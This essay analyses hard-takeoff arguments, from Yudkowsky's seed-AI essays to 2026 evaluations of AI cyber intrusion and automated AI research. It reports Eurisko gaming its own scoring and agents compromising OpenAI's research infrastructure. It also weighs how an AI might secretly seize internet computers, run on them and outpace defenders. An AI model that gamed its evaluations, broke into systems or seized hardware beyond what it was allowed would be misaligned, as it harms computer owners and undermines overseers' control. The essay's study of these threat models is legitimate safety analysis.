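In the 1998 essay, Yudkowsky also treated the whole internet as a possible short-term upper limit on a seed AI's computing power. He allowed that a crude seed AI might need a tenth of the internet of 2018, "plus a penalty for badly distributed programming", and still run very slowly. Taking over the rest would then increase its computing power at most tenfold. He expected most of its room for growth to be in its own wasteful programs.

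Yudkowsky was less confident about speed in that essay than in his later slogans. The philosopher Max More had doubted that human-level AI would lead immediately to something drastically superintelligent, and Yudkowsky repeatedly conceded that More could be right. If the first seed AI was efficient but had no additional computing power to draw on, it might stay at human level for years, though Yudkowsky thought ten years was the upper limit.

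In an earlier draft of *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky planned to run the "Last Program", the seed AI's final run, across the internet. He dropped the idea in the published version because it would be a tempting target for regulation or protest, and because it "created too many opportunities for things to go wrong". Instead, he proposed quietly renting the best available supercomputer for a few days, at a cost of a couple of million dollars.

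Neither reason rules out running an AI on scattered computers. An AI that seized the computers in secret would not need public approval, although just as many things could go wrong.

The plan kept a more modest use for home computers, in which programs such as word processors would share useful tricks through a worldwide pool. Yudkowsky expected this to produce "no greater intelligence than the maximum locally achievable", because the programs would not form a single mind. He also worried that the pool might collect all the easy gains in its first two days and then produce nothing interesting. A sudden gain in resources is therefore not enough to establish a takeoff, because a plateau can follow a jump within days.

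### Breaking in before being brilliant

Yudkowsky thought an AI might need only fairly low-grade reasoning about millions of bytes of machine code, not genius, to take over computers. He compared a human programmer to someone without a visual cortex, the part of the brain that handles sight, who has to paint a picture pixel by pixel. An AI could have a built-in sense for code that people lack. One reader of *Hard Takeoff* replied that acquired skill matters more than having the right sense.

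In 2026 this premise looks much stronger. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's models attacked Zero Energy, a simulated company network. In April, another company's model had become the first to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy has stronger security, and its builders did not plant a way in.

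Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and its chief executive said they had expected it to last much longer. According to Constantin, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools.

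The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not reflect what the public versions would do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes a separate test with less complete results. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Yudkowsky's scenario needs only poorly defended computers, though, so an AI that can break into only some systems could still collect a great many.

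OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability as "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. The institute considers its results consistent with that rating for both Astra models. So AI has become skilled at intrusion while still far from vastly superhuman, much as Yudkowsky supposed. But the models with this skill are among the most capable general models in the world, unlike the stalled, half-clever program in his story.

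Even with this skill, collecting enough machines could take a while. To go from a thousand processors to 10,000 times as many, the AI would need about ten million more. If each captured network supplied a thousand, it would need 10,000 networks. At 15.4 hours each, capturing them one after another would take almost 18 years. If every captured network could run another attacker, the number would double every 15.4 hours and pass 10,000 in about nine days. That calculation assumes that the targets are all as hard as Zero Energy, that nobody interferes, and that an ordinary company network can run the AI that captured it.

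### What scattered machines can run

Today's large models are too big for an ordinary computer's memory. DeepSeek's model takes up about 1.6 terabytes, so a single copy would need at least 100 office computers with 16 gigabytes of memory each.

The machines would also have to work in sequence, because each one needs the previous one's result. If passing each result over the internet takes 20 milliseconds, the model needs about two seconds to produce a token. That is more than 150 times slower than the same model in a data center, and less than a fifth of the speed of a fast typist. A chain of machines can process many texts at once, so a large enough collection could still run many slow copies of the AI. But the AI would lose its fast thinking, which was supposed to be one of its main advantages.

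Training a better model this way would be even harder, because the machines have to keep exchanging updates to the parameters. Sending 1.6 terabytes over a 100-megabit home connection takes about a day and a half, compared with minutes inside a data center. Developers can reduce the delay by compressing the updates or exchanging them less often. A small model can fit on one home computer, which avoids the problem, but it is much less capable.

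None of this was obvious in 2008, when nobody knew what kind of software a capable AI would need. A future AI might design a version of itself that suits scattered machines. But it would have to do so before it had the extra hardware, and in Yudkowsky's scenario it is short of good ideas it can carry out quickly.

The chips that suit large models are mostly in data centers, where customers are usually paying to use them. An AI that took over those chips would displace this paid work, and the customers would probably notice within minutes. Idle office computers are easier to use unnoticed but much less useful.

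### Would anyone respond in time?

The faster the AI improves, the less time it has to keep its stolen machines. Their owners might not react within three days, but if the extra hardware only cuts the takeoff from fifty years to five, they have five years to respond. The premise that nobody responds in time is therefore easy to accept only if the takeoff is already fast, so using it to argue that the takeoff would be fast risks being circular.

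The Conficker worm, a self-spreading program written by people, appeared in November 2008, around the time of *Hard Takeoff*, and infected millions of Windows computers within months. Security companies worked together to block the internet addresses that the worm used to receive instructions, although many machines stayed infected for years. So people could capture computers on the scale Yudkowsky had in mind, but keeping control of them was harder.

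The Zero Energy test had no active defenders, so it is little evidence of how well people would respond. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, the journalist Alexander Martin (2026) reports that a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Over the summer of 2026, models from four companies reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

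Defenders have benefited too. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quotes the center's head, Richard Horne, as saying that large technology providers now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. Horne still expected many more incidents, because attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on a huge scale.

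Three weeks later, the center reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using cheap, capable models on old weaknesses, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

In Yudkowsky's scenario, one AI finds the world's poorly defended computers mostly untouched. In 2026, many attackers and defenders are gaining the skills needed to break into or secure such computers at about the same time. By the time an AI tried to take them over, owners might have secured some and criminals might be using others. That should make the AI's sudden gain smaller, although the attacks on familiar weaknesses show that plenty of easy targets remain.

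Taking over the internet's computers could therefore cause a takeoff lasting days only if the AI is already improving itself, has software suited to the machines it captures, and is close enough to criticality that one large addition of hardware would push it past that point.

### Reading everything

Writers in the 2000s said much less about the internet's text than about its computers. *Hard Takeoff* only mentions an enormous mind that has read all of a field's papers and calls people's inefficient use of their existing experimental data a subtle kind of overhang. Yudkowsky did not say how long an AI would need to use up that overhang.

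Yudkowsky had reasons not to rely heavily on reading. He thought what a mind could extract from its experience mattered more than how much experience it had. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he rejected the idea that AI was a matter of "a few simple principles and a lot of knowledge", which is close to the idea behind Cyc. In the 1998 essay, he wrote that six billion people who know a trillion words are no match for an AI that has heard only a hundred words but has worked out the concept of a letter.

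Bostrom developed the reading argument much further in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He imagined a program that reads with a ten-year-old's understanding, but at the speed of software that was already processing hundreds of millions of web pages. The program thinks faster than an adult and has a better memory but knows far less, so its overall ability might be roughly human. Within a few weeks it has mastered everything in the Library of Congress. It now knows more than any person and thinks much faster, which Bostrom considered enough to make it at least weakly superintelligent.

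This mechanism is attractive because it doesn't require better algorithms or new hardware. People have already produced the knowledge, and the AI only has to take it in. However, Bostrom's example takes weeks and ends at weak superintelligence, so by itself it is not a hard takeoff as defined here. It also depends on Bostrom's condition that the AI reaches roughly human level without having had access to the text, or without having been able to digest it.

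### Models that read first

Language models became capable in the opposite order. A new model starts with random parameters and can't understand anything. During training, which can take months, it repeatedly predicts the next token of a text and adjusts its parameters to predict better. It learns to understand language largely through this process, so by the time it can read well, it has already trained on a large part of the public internet.

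Thirty trillion tokens, the earlier example, is about 22 trillion words. A person who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about half a million years to get through them. Bostrom was right that a machine could absorb far more text than any person and that this would greatly increase its ability. But developers got much of that gain over several years and many models while building up to human-level ability, so that part is no longer available to an AI that has just reached human level.

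Training data still leaves out most private records and unpublished laboratory results, and people keep writing. A capable model can also look up a page it has never seen and read it in seconds. These sources could be valuable, but a model that already knows a lot has much less to gain from reading than Bostrom's program, which started with a child's knowledge.

### Getting more from the same text

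A better learner might still learn a lot from text that today's models have already read. A child has heard perhaps 100 million words by the early teens, while a model trained on 30 trillion tokens has seen more than 200,000 times as many. The comparison is imperfect, because children also learn by seeing and handling things, and evolution has prepared their brains for the task. But it suggests that current training methods are far from the best possible, which fits Yudkowsky's view that people overestimate how much data a good mind needs.

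Some discoveries have also gone unmade because the evidence for them is scattered across separate papers. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one set of medical papers described blood changes in people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, while another set showed that fish oil had opposite effects. The two groups of researchers had hardly cited each other. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment based only on his reading. An AI that could do this across every field might learn a lot without any new data.

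However, the gain would not necessarily be quick. A cluster that needs 100 days to process 30 trillion tokens can process only about 3% of them in three days. To fit into a three-day takeoff, a new learning method would have to learn as much from that 3% as the cluster would otherwise learn from all 30 trillion tokens, or need far less computing per token. Someone would also have to invent the method. If the AI invents it, the speed of the takeoff depends on how fast the AI can improve its own design, and the text is only what it learns from.

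Other knowledge is not on the internet at all. In the comments on *Hard Takeoff*, one reader argued that going online would give an AI only existing knowledge. The AI could form many hypotheses but would have to test them, and the reader gave the Large Hadron Collider as an example. The collider had just been built to look for the Higgs boson, a particle whose mass the standard theory did not predict. In 2008, an AI that had read every physics paper could have narrowed the range of possible masses, but physicists had to run the collider to find the actual mass, which they announced in 2012.

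Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky expected an AI to need far fewer observations than people assume, not none at all. This is plausible for questions that existing data can settle, but some questions depend on a measurement nobody has made. Swanson's proposal needed a clinical trial before anyone could know whether fish oil helped patients. Similarly, an AI that thinks of a new training method can't learn from papers how well the untried method will work on a model nobody has built.

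## A program that rewrites its own code

Running an AI faster, giving it more hardware or copying it does not change its design. Getting far beyond what that design can do requires a better one, and Yudkowsky's central argument was that the AI would find it itself.

### Improving the part that does the improving

People learn and practice, and each discovery helps them make others. But as Yudkowsky pointed out in his 2008 chapter, the brain that makes the discoveries is much the same as it was ten thousand years ago. He thought natural selection has a similar limit. A few of its products, such as sexual reproduction, made evolution faster, but it still works through blind mutation and selection. But an AI could rewrite the code it thinks with. If the new code made it a better programmer, its next rewrite would be better too.

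Yudkowsky gave more detail in a post of 1 December 2008, which he and Hanson reprint. The post divides the causes of any solution into five levels. The lowest is the task itself, such as designing a bridge or a chess program. Above it are what people know about the task, what they know about acquiring knowledge (science, for example), the brain's own algorithms, and whatever designed those algorithms, which for people was natural selection. Human progress changes the lower three levels but barely affects the upper two.

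Suppose an AI uses some algorithm to store and retrieve its memories, and its task is to write a better one. This is an ordinary programming job, much like writing a chess program. But the AI can install the new algorithm in itself, which gives it a better memory for every later task, including its next redesign. The AI's work on the lowest level has changed the level that designs its mind. Yudkowsky thought this was very different from inventing agriculture and using the extra food to support more inventors.

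Some readers objected that recursive self-improvement was nothing new, since engineers already used computers to design better computers. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky answered with a thought experiment about the chip maker Intel. He asked how much Intel's progress would slow down if its engineers had to use computers from 1998, and how much it would speed up if they had computers from 2018 in sealed boxes. He expected little change either way, because progress depended mostly on the engineers' own thinking.

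Yudkowsky also accepted that a program can rewrite itself and gain little. An optimizing compiler, which turns a programmer's code into fast machine instructions, can process its own code and become perhaps 50% faster. But the faster version uses the same optimizations, so there is no second gain. He expected a newly built AI to stall in the same way. Its programmers would have to keep improving it until its own improvements were large enough to lead to others.

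In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky expected the real "FOOM", his term for an AI's rapid self-improvement, only once an AI could do AI theory and not merely edit code. He guessed that this ability would appear at about the time the AI's design could handle whatever people can handle, though he called the intuition untrustworthy. He also allowed that an AI might get there through a chain of improvements that began at a more primitive level.

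Self-improvement is easier to believe if it starts at human-level ability, since people have shown that minds of that ability can make progress in AI. But an AI that has just reached that level is no better at the work than the researchers who built it. To progress thousands of times faster than they do, it would have to think faster, outnumber them with copies of itself, or find out sooner whether its ideas work.

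It can be difficult for an AI to tell whether a change to its code is an improvement. One reader, a professional programmer, asked Yudkowsky how the AI would know that a new memory algorithm was better, since it might store memories faster but retrieve them less accurately. Yudkowsky replied that a sophisticated AI would know what its memory was for and could weigh such trade-offs in a common unit of value. He conceded that if the AI lacked that understanding, human programmers would probably still be doing most of the work.

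### Fermi's pile

Because AI research had been so slow, many people doubted that an intelligence explosion was possible. In his chapter, Yudkowsky responds with an example from nuclear physics. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine". In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team stacked uranium and graphite in Chicago and produced the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction.

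Whether the reaction grew depended on *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes through the neutrons it releases. The reaction grows if *k* is above one and dies out if it is below one. Fermi calculated that the pile would reach *k* = 1 between its 56th and 57th layers. On 2 December, with 57 layers in place, his team pulled out a neutron-absorbing control rod a little at a time. The radiation rose after each pull and then leveled off. At 3:25 p.m., Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and correctly predicted that this time the radiation would keep climbing.

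Yudkowsky drew two lessons. The first is that the speed of AI research is a poor guide to the speed of a finished AI, just as years of slow work in physics were a poor guide to how quickly a nuclear reaction would run. The second is that there is a huge difference between each improvement triggering 0.9994 further improvements on average and triggering 1.0006. At 0.9994, one improvement leads to about 1,667 in total, counting itself, and the process stops. At 1.0006, the expected total has no limit. The physicists added material slowly and steadily, but the pile's behavior changed abruptly when it passed *k* = 1.

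A field that advances slowly can produce something fast, and gradual work can carry a system over a threshold. But even if a program reaches criticality, whether takeoff lasts days also depends on how long each round of self-improvement takes.

### From rounds to days

If each improvement leads to an average of 1.0006 further improvements, the number of improvements per round takes about 1,155 rounds to double. After 100 rounds it has risen by only 6%, while at an average of 0.9994 it has fallen by 6%. The two cases differ hugely only after a great many rounds, and how soon that happens depends on how long it takes to find, build and test an improvement.

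| Round time | Doubling time at 1.0006 | Doubling time at 1.1 | Doubling time at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of a second | 2 minutes | 0.7 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| An hour | 48 days | 7.3 hours | 1 hour |
| A month | 96 years | 7.3 months | 1 month |

If an AI's capability grows in proportion to the number of improvements, a thousandfold rise takes ten doublings. If each improvement leads to 1.1 more and each round takes an hour, this takes about three days. If each round takes a month, it takes six years, or ten months if each improvement leads to two more. An AI could therefore be well past criticality and still have a soft takeoff.

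Yudkowsky considered how long each round of self-improvement would take for humans. A reader asked whether a human who changed the genes that shape the brain would be in the same kind of loop. He answered that the returns would be fairly slow, and that the 18 years each generation takes to grow up would slow them further. He gave no comparable figure for an AI in that discussion or in *Hard Takeoff*, though another reader objected that just compiling a large software project takes a long time.

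### The neutrons that arrived late

The real pile shows how much round time matters. According to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, the pile's radioactivity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing about 16,000-fold. With *k* at 1.0006, that rate implies that a round took about a tenth of a second on average.

Most neutrons in a graphite pile are released at the moment of fission and typically last about a thousandth of a second. If every neutron had been like this, the radioactivity would have doubled in a little over a second. But fragments of split atoms release about 0.65% of the neutrons after a delay averaging about 13 seconds. These delayed neutrons accounted for nearly all of the average time between rounds of fission, because 0.65% of 13 seconds is about 0.08 seconds.

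The reaction in Fermi's pile doubled every two minutes, which people can easily follow, and his team watched it for nearly half an hour before shutting it down. Yudkowsky was therefore wrong to write in his chapter that once this pile existed, things happened "on the timescale of nuclear interactions, not the timescale of human discourse".

The delayed neutrons control the pace only while the reaction depends on them. If *k* exceeds one by more than about 0.65%, the quick neutrons can sustain the reaction alone, which physicists call prompt criticality. At a *k* of 1.02, the radioactivity would double in about a twentieth of a second. Fermi knew this and kept *k* well below the limit.

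AI research also has quick and slow steps. An AI can change a few lines of code and test them in minutes, while a new model may need months of training. As long as progress depends on the slow steps, they limit its pace, even if there are few of them. If the quick steps alone became enough, one more small gain could speed up progress enormously. This possibility is the best argument for a hard takeoff that the analogy with a nuclear pile offers. Physicists had measured the delayed neutrons before they built the pile, but nobody knows how much AI progress would be possible without the slow steps.

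The comparison is also inexact because an AI's improvements could change both its multiplication factor and its round time. They might make the next improvement easier to find or use up the easy ones. The neutrons in a pile do not rearrange its uranium, so *k* stays roughly the same as their number grows.

### Two years, one year, six months

In *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, a revision of a 1996 essay, Yudkowsky (2001) does say how long each round takes. He asked what happens if computing speed doubles every two years and AIs take over the research. This is the speed explosion discussed earlier, in which the doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, for a total of four years.

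The series ends in a burst lasting days, but only after nearly four years, and only if every part of the work speeds up along with the AIs' thinking. If three months of the original two years go to making and installing the new chips, and this part cannot be hurried, ten doublings take six years instead of four. The later doublings take about three months each, however fast the AIs think, so there is no burst at the end.

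Forethought reaches a more general version of this result, using the term "generation time" for the length of a round. When improvement comes in separate rounds, capability can grow without limit in a finite time only if the rounds shrink toward zero quickly enough. Forethought considers that very unlikely, because each kind of improvement probably has some minimum delay. Growth could still be very fast once the rounds reached that minimum, so this objection rules out the infinite series but not a takeoff lasting days.

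By 2008 Yudkowsky thought his essay's opening question sounded "horrifyingly naive". He kept only its general point, that the future would contain a feedback loop that the past lacked.

### Eurisko

The main precedent for a self-improving AI was Eurisko, which Lenat developed around 1980. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as looking at extreme cases. Eurisko stored them in the same form as the concepts they worked on, so a heuristic could also work on other heuristics. For example, if one heuristic was seldom useful, another might create a narrower version of it. Eurisko scored each heuristic and relied more on those that had done well.

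Eurisko's best-known success was in a science-fiction war game in which players designed fleets of spaceships under long, complicated rules. Eurisko tested fleets in simulated battles overnight, and Lenat reviewed the results in the morning. The program settled on a large number of slow, heavily armed ships and won the American championship in 1981. The organizers changed the rules, and it won again the next year with a different fleet. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first victory and Eurisko about 40%.

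Eurisko was less successful at improving itself. One heuristic got a high score by adding its own name to the list of rules that had contributed to valuable discoveries. Lenat eventually had to prevent the program from changing part of its code.

In Yudkowsky's account, Eurisko changed some of its heuristics, and the new ones worked noticeably better and made a few more changes, but then progress stopped. He attributed this to the program's weakness. It was so much worse at finding improvements than the people who designed it that it soon ran out of ones it could find, and its self-improvement died out like a chain reaction in a nuclear pile below criticality.

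One reader disagreed that Eurisko had run out of improvements. He had understood that Lenat grew tired of looking after it. But if Eurisko needed Lenat's regular help to continue, it still was not improving itself on its own.

Hanson, crediting Lenat, took a different lesson from Eurisko. The program learned slowly because it knew so little, so a better approach was to give a machine a great deal of knowledge first. Lenat tried this with Cyc. If Lenat was right, better architecture matters less than a slow accumulation of content, and a sudden rise is less likely. Yudkowsky thought what was missing was better algorithms. He argued that without them, a store like Cyc's contained no real knowledge and was more like a tape recorder playing back human words.

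Eurisko's stall does not show which of these explanations is right, because a program that lacked both knowledge and good algorithms would have stalled either way. It does show that a program's access to its own rules is not enough to cause an intelligence explosion. In the war game, a person checked Eurisko's results about once a day. At that rate, a three-day takeoff would allow only about three checks.

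### A mind that is mostly data

One reader of *Hard Takeoff* thought Yudkowsky was wrong to expect an AI's mind to be mostly code. The reader predicted that a working AI would have fairly little code, which its programmers would already have optimized well. Its mind would consist of a vast number of coefficients and connections produced by a learning process. Improving the code would then bring only limited gains, and the AI might understand its own network as poorly as people understand theirs.

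This description fits today's language models well. The program that runs DeepSeek's model is tiny compared with the model's 1.6 trillion parameters, which hold nearly everything it has learned. Researchers can make small corrections by editing parameters directly, but nobody knows how to make a model much better at research that way. Developers usually get a much better model by changing the training method, the data or the architecture, and then training again.

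The objection does not rule out a loop in which each AI builds a better one. The objector had already agreed that an AI might build a better successor, and another reader replied that if it can, it makes no difference whether anyone calls the result "self". But the loop now takes longer, because a new language model has to be trained. Yudkowsky had written of an AI "directly rewriting your own source code in RAM", the computer's working memory. A program like that could change itself, restart and test the new version within minutes. A language model can write the training code for a better version just as quickly, but the new version can't be tested until it has been trained.

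Forethought describes loops of very different lengths. A model can redesign its scaffold (the program that gives it instructions and tools) in seconds. Improving pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text) takes months per round. Developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. Forethought expects the shortest loops to stop producing gains soon if nothing else changes, because the scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research.

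The Darwin Gödel Machine, built in 2025 by researchers at Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia, illustrates the short loop. It repeatedly rewrote its own scaffold, the code around its language model, and tested the new versions on programming tasks. Over 80 rounds in about two weeks, its score on a set of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%. A round took about four hours on average, and most of that was probably spent on testing. At that pace, a three-day takeoff would allow about 17 rounds, and each would have to raise capability by roughly half to reach a thousandfold gain. The language model stayed the same, so the system was improving only how it used an existing model.

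Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, is closer to what Yudkowsky described. Gemini language models write programs, and automatic tests select the best ones. AlphaEvolve sped up a calculation used in training Gemini by 23%, which shortened Gemini's overall training time by 1%. An AI thus helped to produce its successor, and it cut the engineering work on the calculation from weeks to days. But it would take about 69 successive reductions of 1% to halve the training time.

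### AI research inside OpenAI

AI agents were doing a considerable amount of AI research by late 2026. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organization. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

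EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's newer estimates of how often agents finish research tasks without human intervention.

| Kind of task | Period | Success without human intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | March 2026 | 23% |
| The same | October 2026 | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | March 2026 | 13% |
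| The same | October 2026 | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 1 August to 18 October 2026 | 79% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 1 August to 18 October 2026 | 25% |

Success on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months, and success on the longer ones nearly tripled. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the figures do not measure ability alone.

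The differences between kinds of work matter as much as the trend. A research project is a chain of tasks, and OpenAI pointed out that a failure at any step can hold up the whole process. An agent with a 46% chance of completing each of five successive tasks would get through all five unaided only about 2% of the time. Retrying and checking would improve those odds, but only if a person or a program noticed the failures. High-level planning was still a minimal part of what OpenAI's agents did. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the company as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

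OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents, a question that resembles Yudkowsky's thought experiment about Intel. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power, according to EconoTimes. If output were proportional to headcount, this would mean agents make a team about 1.7 times as productive, or about 1.3 times if output rose only with the square root of headcount. These answers are opinions about a hypothetical trade, not measurements, but they suggest that AI now contributes more to its own development than Yudkowsky thought computers contributed to chip design in 2008.

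Model quality has also been improving faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for how poorly 13 models predict a fixed sample of the company's code. The error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the new rate, four years of the earlier progress would take about seven months.

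Some of this acceleration may have come from AI doing research. But OpenAI's computing power also grew significantly over the same period, and the trend alone doesn't show how much each contributed. If AI's help caused all of it, the feedback loop is already strong, although four years of progress in seven months is still much slower than decades of progress in three days.

### The wait for results

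The slow steps are now easy to identify. OpenAI says computing power is one limit on progress and expects it to matter more as other obstacles shrink. The tasks that are hardest to automate will also take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

Suppose that training a new model takes 100 days and that each model is twice as capable as the last. Ten doublings would take 1,000 days, even if the AI thought instantly. The AI could also shorten the training. If each generation halved the training time of the next, the runs would take 100 days, 50 days, 25 days and so on, for a total of about 200 days. Only the last few runs would fit into three days. Developers might also prefer to use the time saved to train a more capable model instead of finishing sooner.

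A takeoff could be faster if each training run included many improvements. An AI could test hundreds of ideas on small models and put the best ones into one large run, so it might need only two or three long runs to become vastly superhuman, though these would still take months. To get there in days, the AI would need large gains from adjusting a finished model or its scaffold, or a new kind of learning that does not require long training. Neither is impossible, and an AI that is good at AI theory would presumably look for both.

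People also lengthen each round by checking what the AI has done. In July 2026, OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused an important stage of training for its latest models intended for release for about two weeks, which is longer than an entire hard takeoff would last. A developer in a greater hurry might skip such checks, and an AI acting without permission certainly would, but neither could skip the training itself.

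The argument from recursive self-improvement gives a reason, without assuming a fast takeoff, to expect AI progress to accelerate. In 2026 people can partly check its premises by observing AIs that improve training code and complete research tasks. The argument supports a takeoff lasting days only if each round of self-improvement takes hours or less and the rounds keep producing large gains. Yudkowsky could reasonably imagine such rounds in 2008 because he expected an AI to be a program that understood and edited its own code. But he did not argue separately that the rounds would be that short, and the AI systems people later built take months to train.

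## Why a gradual rise was thought unlikely

Yudkowsky did not estimate how long a round of self-improvement would take an AI, but he had two broader reasons to doubt that AI would pass human ability gradually. He thought that a self-improving process must either die out or grow explosively. He also saw the evolution of humans from apes as a hint that small changes to a mind's design could make it vastly more powerful.

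### Flatline or FOOM

*Hard Takeoff* begins by describing how our ancestors' brains improved at a steady or slowly rising pace under natural selection, and how human knowledge later grew roughly exponentially. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to follow neither pattern, because self-improvement would change the shape of its growth, much as reinvesting the interest on a bond turns steady growth into compound growth.

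He concluded that such a process should either "peter out rapidly" or "go FOOM". It would rise at a pace people could follow only if it obeyed exactly the right law of diminishing returns, which he compared to flying through a keyhole. A later LessWrong post, *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, includes a stronger summary, in which the likelihood of anything like human-scale progress is "unbelievably low".

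Yudkowsky also asked why the easy improvements should run out at or below the level of human brains rather than far above it. This is a good question, since nothing suggests that our brains are close to a limit. But it concerns how capable an AI could become, and even a large increase in capability could happen slowly.

### What the growth equation allows

The equation for compound interest, dy/dt = m·y, has a more general form:

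dy/dt = m · y^*a*

Here *y* is the AI's capability, which starts at 1, and *m* is its initial growth rate. The exponent *a* measures how strongly each gain feeds back into further growth.

If *a* is below 1, capability keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each year. If *a* is 1, growth is exponential and the doubling time stays the same. If *a* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and y becomes infinite after a time of 1/((*a* − 1)m). Nobody expects real capability to become infinite, so the equation would have to stop fitting before then.

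The time needed for a thousandfold rise is

T = (1 − 1000^(1 − *a*)) / ((*a* − 1)m),

or about 6.9/m if *a* is 1. The table compares an AI whose capability is at first growing at a rate of 100% a year with one that starts at 100% a day.

| *a* | Thousandfold rise, starting at 100% a year | Thousandfold rise, starting at 100% a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61 years | 61 days |
| 0.9 | 10 years | 10 days |
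| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 days |
| 1.1 | 5 years | 5 days |
| 1.5 | 1.9 years | 1.9 days |
| 2 | 1 year | 1 day |

The two columns differ only in their units. The exponent *a* determines the shape of the growth and *m* determines its speed. An AI that starts out growing 100% a year takes between one and 61 years to finish at every value of *a* in the table. It would need an exponent of about 123 to finish in three days.

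Yudkowsky was right that *a* is unlikely to be exactly 1. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that economists call this case a "knife-edge". But a gradual rise doesn't require it. At 0.9 the AI keeps improving, and at 1.1 its growth does not become explosive within days unless it was already improving extraordinarily fast. When *a* is above 1, the equation does end in a burst of very fast growth, but at *a* = 2 people would first see most of a year of acceleration.

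Ord also points out that there is more room between exponential growth and growth that becomes infinite in a finite time than this equation suggests. If capability, y, grows at a rate proportional to y times the logarithm of y, it eventually exceeds every exponential but remains finite at any given time. This could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of AI researchers grew.

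One of Yudkowsky's readers called the choice between flatline and FOOM a false dichotomy, because m can have any value and no line separates fast from slow. *Why AI may not foom* makes the same point with rabbit populations and bank balances, which can grow exponentially but slowly enough for people to control.

The post also estimates the growth rate. It assumes that an AI matches all the world's AI researchers in 2080, after 80 years of research. The AI then adds one year's worth of research per year to a stock of 80, so the stock grows by 1.25% a year. At that rate it doubles in about 55 years (the post gives 58).

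This example measures software by the work that went into it, but twice as much research might produce a program far more than twice as good. Software improvements alone have recently doubled training efficiency about every 4.5 months, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* An AI that only kept up that pace would complete ten doublings in under four years, compared with more than five centuries in the 2012 example. The timescale therefore depends heavily on the measure, although neither measure gives a takeoff lasting days.

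### Is the human timescale a small target?

A commenter objected that because Yudkowsky had disclaimed quantitative predictions, he could not rule out a takeoff of six months. Yudkowsky replied that he only had to show how narrow the human timescale was. He compared this to estimating the size of the keyhole the asteroid Apophis must pass through to hit Earth, which doesn't require predicting its exact path. He also compared the human timescale to the temperatures people can live in, since most places in the universe are much colder or much hotter. He expected an AI to be "either so slow as to be bottlenecked, or so fast as to be FOOM".

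Astronomers can judge the chance of an asteroid impact because they have measured the asteroid's orbit and know how large their errors might be, but Yudkowsky had no such measurements for AI. The range of human timescales is also fairly wide. People could take part in events that unfolded over a week, over fifty years, or at any pace in between, and fifty years is about 2,600 times as long as a week.

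The commenter's better reply was that an AI's pace is not a random draw. People would do all the work of improving the AI, possibly for many years, until it became very intelligent. Even then, it would depend on the human economy for its parts for a time. Growth therefore starts at a human pace, and any faster growth has to develop from there. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later debated Yudkowsky, similarly argues that an AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before one that is great at it.

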